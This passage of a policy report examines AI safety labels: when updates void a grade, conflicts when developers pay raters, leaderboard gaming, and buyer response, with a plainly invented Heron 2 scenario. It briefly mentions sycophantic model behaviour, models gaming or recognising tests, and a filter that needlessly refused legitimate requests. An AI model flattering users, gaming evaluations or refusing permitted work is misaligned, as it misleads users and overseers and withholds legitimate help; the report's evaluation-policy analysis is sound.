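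METR's example framework would run lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is stricter than Anthropic's former fourfold rule. But compute thresholds can miss changes that take very little compute, such as a retrained personality or a new system prompt. METR therefore also includes tests after each stage of later training and before the model gets new tools. It wrote the framework as a sample for developers to adapt and does not necessarily endorse it.

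OpenAI's rule on small updates is partly circular, because the company has to test an update to find out whether the gain was unexpectedly large. The rule may not survive the framework rewrite that Axios reported, though OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the passage METR quotes doesn't say how much modification is substantial.

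Nearly all the companies' triggers depend on whether a model has become more capable. The GPT-4o update made the model behave worse without making it obviously better at anything dangerous, so it is hard to see which trigger it would have set off. The EU code mentions a model's tendencies, but only in connection with systemic risks.

The Future Society's proposal on OECD.AI would match the risk assessment to the type of update. New features, greater capabilities and launches on new platforms would require a comprehensive assessment. Minor performance improvements and tools for programmers would require a simplified assessment or none. The proposal would also encourage developers to make safety improvements.

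The top category looks too broad. Its examples include a longer maximum answer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. If every update that could increase risk needed a full assessment, each of the five developers would have needed about 13 a year. At Brundage and colleagues' prices for an AAL-1 audit, those would cost each developer between $4 million and $8 million a year. A large developer could afford this, but many of the assessments would overlap.

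The bottom category carries a different risk, because a harmful update can look harmless before release. The GPT-4o update would have looked like a minor improvement and might have been exempt. Safety improvements need a check too. The filter that allowed Fable 5 to return to service also blocked some legitimate coding requests, and a similar filter at the hospital might refuse a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Running a short standard test on every update would be safer than relying on the developer's description.

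### How other fields certify products that change

Medical software has the same problem, since a program that reads scans may improve as its maker retrains it. Under a law passed in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan, but other significant changes still need a new application.

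This would suit filter updates well. Alder and its rater could agree in advance that Alder may add rules to the filter, provided the new version blocks at least as many attacks and refuses no more than a set share of harmless questions. Such plans are less suited to retraining a general-purpose model, because its failures are harder to predict. The maker of a scan reader knows roughly what could go wrong, whereas OpenAI did not think to test its model for flattery.

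FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for American federal agencies, sorts changes into classes. Under rules FedRAMP published in 2025, a provider can carry out routine, recurring work such as patching without telling anyone. It reports moderate ("adaptive") changes after making them and gives notice before "transformative" ones. A change that moves the service into a different security category needs a new assessment. This spares agencies from reading about every patch, but the provider classifies its own changes and has an incentive to choose a lighter class.

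Some new Teslas lost safety ratings in 2021 because a part had changed. That May, Tesla announced that it was dropping radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America and relying on cameras. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, removed its check marks for features such as automatic emergency braking from cars built on or after 27 April. It kept the crash-test stars, since removing radar doesn't weaken a car's body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, withdrew its top award for the Model 3, then restored it later that year after testing the new version.

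NHTSA handled the change much as an AI rater should. Two cars with the same name and model year had different equipment, and buyers could tell from the build date which one they had. The agency withdrew only the ratings that depended on the missing part, and it did so before anyone had shown that the cameras were worse. Tesla did well in the later tests, but buyers could not have known that in May.

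### Heron 2's first year

The example below applies these ideas to the label that Quayside Assessment issued on 1 October 2026. Alder's changes, the hospital's changes and the test results are all invented. The label "stands" if nothing about the rated version has changed. "Noted" means the grade remains valid, with a dated remark in the public register.

| Date | Change | Status of the label |
|---|---|---|
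| October 2026 | Alder adds a line to the default system prompt about how to write dates | Noted |
| December 2026 | Alder points the alias "heron-2" to a new snapshot with a warmer tone | Stands for heron-2-0914; the new snapshot has no label |
| January 2027 | Alder compresses the weights of heron-2-0914 without announcing it | Suspended, then reinstated under a new identifier |
| February 2027 | Alder adds rules to the filter to stop a new jailbreak | Noted, with a retest of misuse within 14 days |
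| June 2027 | Alder turns on web search by default | Must be reissued |
| August 2027 | The hospital fine-tunes the model on 3,000 of its own letters | Stands for Alder's version; must be reissued for the hospital's |

The specimen label's conditions cover the snapshot, the filters and the tools, but not the system prompt, which changed in October. Quayside should add the system prompt to the conditions. A quick run of the standard tests finds no difference from before the change, so a remark is enough.

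December's change doesn't affect the hospital, because the hospital pinned the snapshot. A bank that used the alias is now using an unrated model. The label is still accurate for the old snapshot, but the bank may not realise that its grade no longer applies unless Alder's service reports the new snapshot with each reply.

In January the hospital's software detects that the code has changed. A snapshot's identifier should never refer to two different sets of weights, so Quayside suspends the label and tests the compressed model on 2,000 prompts about facts. It fails 70 of them, or 3.5%. The 95% range is 2.8% to 4.4%, which is within the C band, and the other two grades are also unchanged. Alder gives the compressed version its own identifier, and Quayside reinstates the label for it nine days later. If the model had failed 90 prompts, the range would have extended past 5%, and Quayside would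 have had to test more or publish "C to D".

The February filter is an urgent fix, and suspending the label would punish Alder for making it quickly. Quayside had agreed to a plan for such updates, so the label stays in place with a note that the misuse grade awaits a retest. The prompt injection grade probably needs only a quick check, but Quayside should also count needless refusals.

The label expires on 31 March. Quayside carries out a full assessment and issues a new label with the same grades, valid until the end of September.

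When the model gains web search in June, it can read pages written by strangers, so its old B for prompt injection becomes weak evidence of how well it resists such attacks. Its answers to factual questions may improve, but somebody has to measure that too. Customers who can turn search off keep the existing label, and the rest have to wait for a new one.

By August the hospital has a model that only it uses. Alder can't vouch for it, and a private audit costing $300,000 or more would be hard to justify for one hospital. Quayside could instead sell automated reruns of its standard tests, which would show whether the safeguards still worked after the fine-tuning. The hospital's doctors would have to check the letters themselves. If the model no longer refused dangerous requests, the hospital could still use it to draft letters for staff, but it shouldn't let patients talk to it at night.

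Four of the six changes need only quick tests or none. If every change voided the label, Alder would have needed up to six new ratings and would have had good reason to make changes quietly or leave problems unfixed.

### Models that anyone can download

Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models out of their trigger proposal because a developer can't disclose changes that other people make. But a label fits an open-weight model better than a hosted one in one respect. If the hospital downloaded the model and ran it on its own computers, nobody could silently update it, and the hospital could check the hash of the files against the label without trusting anyone but the rater.

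The drawback is that the developer can't repair the hospital's copy, so the hospital would have to install any new filter itself. If the rater revoked a label, it could publish the hashes of the affected files, and sites that distribute models could show a warning next to those files.

Most copies soon differ from the original. People compress a popular model to fit smaller computers, fine-tune it for other tasks, or deliberately remove its refusals. Each version has a different hash, so the original's label rightly doesn't apply to it. But a seller may still advertise the original's grade, and few buyers will know to check. A label scheme would have to forbid this and let sellers say only that their product derives from a rated model.

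Companies that host open-weight models can run the same model in different configurations. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Groq, another host, does not disclose this. A hospital that read a label for gpt-oss-120b and then signed up with a host would need to know which version it was getting. Since the host controls the configuration, it should be the one to apply for a label and report changes.

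The grade for misuse needs different treatment, because a criminal won't use the version with its safeguards intact. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, recommends fine-tuning a model during dangerous-capability tests if the company plans to release the weights. A rater could do the same and publish two misuse grades, one for the files as released and one after a standard attempt to remove the safeguards. A model might get a B on the first and an E on the second. The hospital could rely on the B for its own unmodified copy, while a government judging whether the release was wise would care much more about the E.

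## Whether ratings stay honest when the developer pays or rates itself

Alder AI paid Quayside Assessment for the Heron 2 label, and Quayside would presumably like Alder's next contract too. If Quayside gives a D, Alder can hire someone else next time. Rival raters know this, so they can compete for Alder's business by being lenient. A developer that rates itself has an even more direct interest in a good grade.

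Defenders of this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, reply that a rater depends on its reputation, because nobody will pay for grades that buyers no longer believe. Both pressures are real, and evidence from other fields gives some idea of which is stronger.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

In July 1974 the credit rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had begun charging issuers in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because Moody's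 was rating the same ones.

S&P raised its ratings by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It raised them only where the conflict of interest was greater, for example where the issuer was likely to pay higher fees.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those paid by investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Having buyers pay also creates problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings favor the paying investor's position, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. A hospital that had already built its service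 on Heron 2 might likewise prefer not to pay for a D rating.

The S&P study suggests that who pays the fee can affect grades even at an established agency. The effect could be larger for AI, because a rater with five clients loses a fifth of its business when one leaves. Mistakes are also harder to spot in AI ratings, because a bond eventually defaults or is repaid, but a hospital may never learn that its model deserved a lower grade for misuse.

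### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

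- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

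Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, just below the limit, but only 19% belonged there. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although measuring a textile plant properly cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

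The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Plants under the new system also polluted less, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

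Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than a comparison of two rating agencies. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

Rating AI models differs from checking factory pollution in two ways. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two competent experts might disagree about whether a model is close to helping someone build a weapon. The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters severely, and about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once in the year before the study. A developer with a bad AI label might lose only some sales, which gives it less reason to improve its model than those plants had to cut pollution.

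### Labels that checked too little

Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, shows what can happen when almost nobody checks a manufacturer's claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, applied for the label for 20 fake products from four fake companies. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), 15 products got it, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It rejected two products and hadn't decided on three when the investigation ended.

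Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. In two of those cases, the controls worked because the programme itself had chosen the verifying firm. These are only two cases, but they fit the results from Gujarat.

GAO set out to deceive Energy Star, so its test doesn't measure how often real manufacturers lie. It also didn't examine the checks on products already in shops. Energy Star later tightened its certification and enforcement (Wendt, *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*). A fictitious frontier developer would have more trouble getting a label, because there are so few real ones. It would be easier to get away with inventing a failure rate for a real model. GAO claimed that its fictitious heat pump was more efficient than any certified product, and Energy Star didn't question the claim.

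Outside certifiers can be lax too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year and had reportedly revoked only two in ten years. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that 5.4% of the popular sites with its seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without. The seal seems to have attracted sites that needed to look respectable.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of this finding. It said that 12% of applicants failed and every successful one had to change something first. Edelman's measure came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, and it counted spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules mostly didn't restrict. So part of the problem was that the seal covered less than visitors assumed. AI labels could easily mislead people in the same way.

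A competing seal, BBBOnLine, charged websites almost as much but examined them more carefully. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but the result suggests that a rater can take a client's money and still do a decent job. BBBOnLine issued only 631 of these seals before it stopped accepting applicants, so a strict rater may lose the market to a lenient one even if it does better work.

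### What AI developers let raters see

Developers can also influence a rating by choosing what to submit. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. It measures preference rather than safety, but a developer could also choose what to submit to a safety test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's vision leaderboard. A developer could test many variants and release the one that scored best, while the other scores stayed private. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers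 work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer may test several variants, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

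They do overlap, but that partly supports the criticism. If luck alone can separate identical models by 17 points, a developer that publishes the higher score benefits from luck. Fresh votes are a better answer because they correct the published score, but they don't reveal the scores that stayed private. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier reply from Arena had skipped over this point.

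The ranked model may also differ from the one people can get. According to Willison (2025), Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to please voters, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test private variants and withdraw them. But a developer that wants a score listed before public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

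Safety evaluators depend on developers for time and access. SecureBio's four days with Astra were shorter than usual, but outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, an evaluator at Palisade Research told NPR. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, also has a business relationship to promote Anthropic's products.

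None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. But changing who pays wouldn't make raters fully independent, because a developer could still punish a critical rater by giving it less access next time.

### Choosing and paying the rater

Of the changes made in Gujarat, random assignment most directly prevents developers from shopping for a lenient rater. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. NPR reports that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, and perhaps three or four of them could test a given model for biological risks. A lottery among three raters would still take the choice away from the developer. Each rater would expect to rate the same developer again, but being lenient wouldn't improve its chances of being chosen.

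The lottery would have to exclude raters with serious conflicts of interest, such as Accenture for an Anthropic model. It couldn't exclude everyone with a personal connection, because the field is so small that most experts have worked with people at the companies. Brundage and colleagues want raters to disclose their financial ties, and want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. Both rules look workable if the waiting period is short enough to leave some qualified people available.

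Pooling fees would copy the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, and it would be easier to organise because there are few clients. If six developers each kept two models supplied with 90-day labels, they would need about 48 ratings a year, which would cost $14 million to $29 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices for an AAL-1 audit. A levy could easily raise that. The scheme, not the developers, should set the fee high enough to cover a thorough job, because a fund that paid the old market price in Gujarat would probably have got audits no better than the old ones.

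The scheme should also set a minimum testing period and a standard list of what the developer must provide, because funding alone doesn't give a rater access to the model.

### Checking the rater's work

Back-checks would probably suit AI better than they suited factories, because a second team can test the same fixed snapshot of a model a month later, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. Repeating a fifth of the 48 ratings would mean about ten back-checks a year. Universities or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could do them, since neither would be competing for the original work.

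A scheme would have to allow for chance. If two honest teams each use 1,000 different prompts on a model that fails 4% of the time, their results will usually differ by no more than 1.7 percentage points, so one difference of that size proves little. Averaged over ten ratings, differences between honest teams should mostly stay within about half a point, so a rater whose failure rates averaged a full point too low would have to explain why.

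The scheme could also copy Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, but only for hazards where testers can count failures. A rater paid to agree with a second expert about the danger of a new weapon might just guess what that expert would say.

Rotation looks much less promising. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors still filed false reports. In AI, rotation would also waste raters' scarce knowledge of a developer's systems. Random assignment already changes the rater fairly often.

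Hidden tests resemble the unannounced visits in Gujarat. They stop a developer from preparing for the exact questions and don't require more raters, but they don't stop a rater from knowingly reporting a better grade than the model earned.

A hidden test also becomes less secret each time someone uses it on a hosted model, because the prompts pass through the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from 0 to 70%. Arena objects that this benchmark is a static set of 500 items with an automated judge, so the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard. It is still a reasonable warning for fixed safety tests. Raters would have to keep writing new prompts, and a model might recognise even those as a test.

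### Making false grades costly

Gujarat could already decertify auditors for false reports before the experiment began, but the threat wasn't enough without regular checks. Back-checks would make the threat more credible. If a small field had only three qualified raters, though, banning one would remove a third of its capacity, and the authority might hesitate to do it. Fines or a temporary ban on new work would be easier to impose.

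Edelman suggests that certifiers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe's terms instead told users not to rely on its seal, which defeats the purpose of a seal. Because the tests are so uncertain, liability for every wrong grade would probably drive small AI raters out of business. Liability only for knowingly false or negligent grades would be fairer, and would fit with the protection that Brundage and colleagues want for good-faith auditors. A developer that concealed evidence or submitted a different model should itself be liable.

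Liability doesn't help if the rater is asked too narrow a question, because an honest answer can still mislead buyers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software, which appear too narrow to have changed what employers do. The label scheme should therefore specify which hazards to test instead of leaving that choice to the developer and its rater.

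### Publishing every grade a developer seeks

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 6%, a D on the Heron 2 scale. In a test with 500 prompts, it has about a 15% chance of failing less than 5% of them and getting a C. If the developer orders ten separate tests, the chance of at least one C is about 80%. If the developer then publishes only a C, buyers see the wrong grade even if all ten raters were honest.

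Publishing every result would solve this, and Singh and colleagues recommend it for Arena, along with a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The four changes in Gujarat included nothing similar, because auditors there already had to send their reports to the regulator. That requirement didn't stop plants from choosing lenient auditors, so publication can't replace random assignment.

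Developers need to test unfinished models privately, and they might do less of it if every bad result became public. A scheme could separate private tests from official ratings by having the developer register a snapshot of the model before its official rating begins. The result would then be published whatever it was. Arena has a similar rule for models already on public release: it won't stop a test once it has started. This rule needs no extra raters and costs little more than a web page, so a label scheme should adopt it from the start.

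### When to trust a self-assessment

Self-assessment can work for hazards that outsiders can spot-check, such as prompt injection and false statements, but only if the penalty for a false grade is large enough. Suppose a false grade brings in $10 million and one in five false grades is checked. The penalty has to exceed $50 million if the checks catch every false grade they examine, and $100 million if they miss half. Losing the label for a few months probably wouldn't be enough.

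If nobody carries out those checks, the hospital should treat Alder's own B for prompt injection as advertising. Spot checks are not enough for grades on help with weapons, advanced hacking or a model's ability to hide its aims. Those grades need a rater that the developer didn't choose and whose access to the model the developer can't restrict. If the developer chooses and pays the rater, and nobody checks the work, an outside grade may be worse than a self-assessment because the hospital would be more likely to believe the outside grade.

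## Whether buyers and deployers act on labels

An accurate grade improves safety only if buyers see the label, understand it, and care enough about a better grade to choose a different model, and if developers respond by improving theirs. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of hospitals looked at the label before buying, 60% of those read it correctly, and 30% of those then chose a safer model than they otherwise would have, the label would change about 13% of purchases. Even 13% could matter a lot, because a developer that fixes a fault to win over the attentive buyers usually fixes it for everyone else too.

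### Security labels on smart devices

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested how much a label changes what people choose. They recruited 3,000 British adults and removed 82 who failed attention checks. Each remaining participant made 20 imaginary purchases, ten for each of two devices, such as a security camera and a smart TV. For each purchase, participants could choose one of three versions at various prices, some labelled and some not, or decline all three. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven labels.

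| Label | Odds ratio, compared with no label | Chance of choosing the labelled device |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A, on a scale of A to G | 3.56 | 78% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 46% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 76% |
| Facts: long security support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 84% |
| The same facts, with a security icon | 5.46 | 85% |
| Facts: short support, data shared with third parties | 2.09 | 68% |

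The last column converts each odds ratio into the chance that a typical participant would choose the labelled device over an unlabelled one with the same price and functions.

Surprisingly, people preferred a device with a D, and even one whose label disclosed short support and data sharing, to a device with no label. Only the G deterred buyers, and that effect was clearly significant only for security cameras. But each participant saw only one kind of label, so nobody had to choose between an A and a D. In a shop where most devices had an A, the D would probably do worse.

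Functions mattered much more than grades. The average odds ratio for premium functions was 11.8, so roughly 77% of people would choose an unlabelled premium device over a basic one with an A grade at the same price. A hospital may well choose a very capable unrated model over a weaker one with good grades in the same way.

Participants were willing to pay extra for every label except the one graded G. They would pay about as much for two of the factual labels as for premium functions, except on TVs. For the other labels, they would pay 40% as much on average. The purchases were hypothetical, though. Johnson and colleagues warned participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but also note that intentions explain only about a third of actual behaviour.

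Of the 250 participants who commented on the graded labels, 48% wanted a better explanation of the grades or the risks they covered, and only 4% wanted to know whether the manufacturer had assigned the grade itself. Consumers may therefore overlook the assurance level, although it can matter as much as the letter grade.

The experiment seems to favour labels with facts over labels with a single grade, but its factual labels had only a few items. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*. Participants first expected the labels with more information to help them most, but after comparing products they moved towards designs that took less effort to read. A label for AI models could therefore show the hazard grades and expiry date on the front, with the other details one click away.

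### Labels on AI products

The results for AI are less consistent. Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 100, told them that the AI had earned a certification label, and asked again. In high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, average trust rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. In low-stakes uses, such as music recommendations, trust rose from 67 to 73. People still trusted certified AI in high-stakes uses less than uncertified AI in low-stakes uses.

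The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a label, and participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, so the measured gains may be larger than the labels' real effect.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in four separate groups to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser. The first learned nothing about its quality, the second read that a reliable agency had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. The fourth group had a certified human adviser. The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust, even though a mathematical proof is about the strongest evidence possible.

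The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. With about 130 people per group, the second study could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation, and some of the effects in the Swiss study were that small. But Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. They also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important. People may ignore a certificate when they decide, even if they sincerely value it when asked.

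Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust much more than the certificate did. A hospital may react the same way and give one bad letter during its own trial more weight than a good grade. This would be reasonable if the letter revealed a real weakness, but a single success shouldn't cancel out a D grade.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a graded AI label. Christina Pfeuffer showed 100 German speakers fictitious smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green label, or with none, assigned at random. Trust, intention to use the product and the price people would pay all rose with the grade. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reacted more strongly to the grade, which is mildly encouraging for labels aimed at professional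 buyers.

Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. This is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects a red grade can leave its model unrated and buyers will treat it as average. If only developers with good grades publish them, unrated models will be worse than average, and buyers who treat them as average will overrate them. Pfeuffer concludes that labels with several levels should be compulsory. A large buyer could get much of the same benefit by treating unrated models as if they had the lowest grade.

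A red label also didn't lower people's opinion of the brand, so labels may put less pressure on developers. But participants saw each brand only once before rating it, so this is weak evidence about a developer whose models get bad grades year after year.

Warnings to people who are already using a chatbot seem to have even less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, or a warning about flattery, with or without an explanation of its effects. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The warnings lowered moral trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a person with average trust to about the 43rd percentile. They had little effect on how far people followed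 the chatbot's advice.

A hospital should use the grade when it chooses a model, but should not expect an on-screen warning to protect patients. Singapore's government has been similarly cautious. In May, its Ministry of Digital Development and Information was still consulting companies on how its proposed "nutrition labels" could shape behaviour, and it described labels as a complement to baseline rules such as age checks in app stores.

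### What restaurant grades did

None of these experiments measured whether labels reduced harm. The best-known attempt to measure this concerns the restaurant hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified debates over adoption and found that the fall in illness was cited in 61% of them.

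Ho and colleagues argue that Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades didn't cause the drop in foodborne illness. In the mid-1990s, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers tightened their safety practices. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the recovery look like an effect of the grades.

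Between 1997 and 1999, the salmonella rate fell from 20.0 to 11.8 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues also applied the original statistical method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. They found nearly the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

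Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal, in a paper also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They stand by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but accept that the fall is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak. The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the data don't show that they did.

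Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers or offer evidence against them. So the grades may have changed what restaurants and diners did without measurably improving health. AI labels could have the same result if developers raised their grades by fixing faults that rarely hurt anyone.

Showing people the information where they make their choice also seems to help. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied the display of San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert for the worst ones. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some improved their hygiene. The equivalent for AI models would be to display the grade next to the price wherever customers select a model,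 with a prominent alert when a rater revokes a label.

Anyone evaluating an AI label would have the same difficulty finding a fair comparison, because hospitals everywhere can buy the same models. One option is to send the labels to a random half of purchasing departments for six months and compare what each half buys. Serious injuries would probably be too rare to count, but researchers could count the wrong doses that doctors catch in draft letters, which should be far more common. Similarly, Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, but around 1,700 confirmed cases.

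### How organisations buy

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, mostly judging products for their own use. A hospital can have someone read all nine fields of the Heron 2 label, ask the rater questions and run a trial. It can also write grades into its purchasing rules, so that choosing a safer model doesn't depend on a manager noticing the label.

Some buyers in other fields already require a minimum rating or an authorisation. Some companies buy only cars with five safety stars, and cloud providers seek FedRAMP authorisation because it lets them sell to American federal agencies. One such purchasing rule can influence a developer more than thousands of consumers who slightly prefer a better grade.

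The simplest purchasing rule is a minimum grade, such as "nothing below C for false statements". It is easy to apply, but it reduces the grade to pass or fail, because a model with an A gets no more credit than one with a C. A developer whose model has reached C would have little reason to keep improving it.

The hospital could instead give points for grades. Suppose it awards 50 points for its own clinical trial, 20 for the label and 30 for price. The cheapest offer gets all 30 price points, and an offer twice as expensive gets 15. Both models do equally well in the trial, but the safer one earns 18 points for its grades and the other earns 10. The safer model can cost up to 36% more and still win. If the label were worth only 5 points and the trial 65, the safer model could cost only about 7% more. The label's weight determines how much a better grade is worth to a developer, and with a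 token weight, a better grade would hardly justify the cost of an audit.

Combining both methods would work best. The hospital could set minimum grades for self-harm and prompt injection, where a bad result would be unacceptable whatever the price, and award points for the rest. It should also state in the tender how it will treat models that are unrated or labeled "not gradable".

Documentation can support a label but can't replace it. The EU's AI Act guarantees documents to a hospital building its own service, and these would help its engineers connect the model safely. But two developers can describe their models' limits in different terms, and the hospital would still have to decide which model's limits are worse. A buyer could require both a label and documentation, and ask the developer to confirm that they refer to the same snapshot of the model.

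The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, claims that developers routinely use contracts to disclaim liability and pass it to customers who have little ability to test the model. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its account may be one-sided. A hospital should still ask for a contract that requires prompt notice of a suspended or revoked label and lets the hospital leave without a penalty. One hospital may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a group of hospitals that buys together has a better chance.

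### Whether insurers would charge less for a better grade

Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers will reward audited models. An insurer that wanted to base its prices on grades would need to know how much claims differ between grades, and that could take a long time to learn. Suppose 2% of hospitals that use B-rated models make a claim each year, compared with 3% of those that use C-rated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 3,800 hospital-years of data for each grade, and most of the models would be obsolete by the time it had collected them.

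Insurers cover new risks before they have good data, and they could use a grade as one piece of evidence. Requiring a valid label as a condition of cover would also be easier for them than working out a discount for each grade. This would give hospitals a strong reason to track the expiry date. But the policy would have to allow time to change models, or a hospital could suddenly lose its cover because no rater was free to renew the label.

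### False assurance

The most obvious danger is that people will read a good grade as a guarantee. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 thought the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. Pfeuffer told participants that a green label meant a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a high degree. They trusted green products more, even though she gave no thresholds and didn't explain how the seven criteria became one grade.

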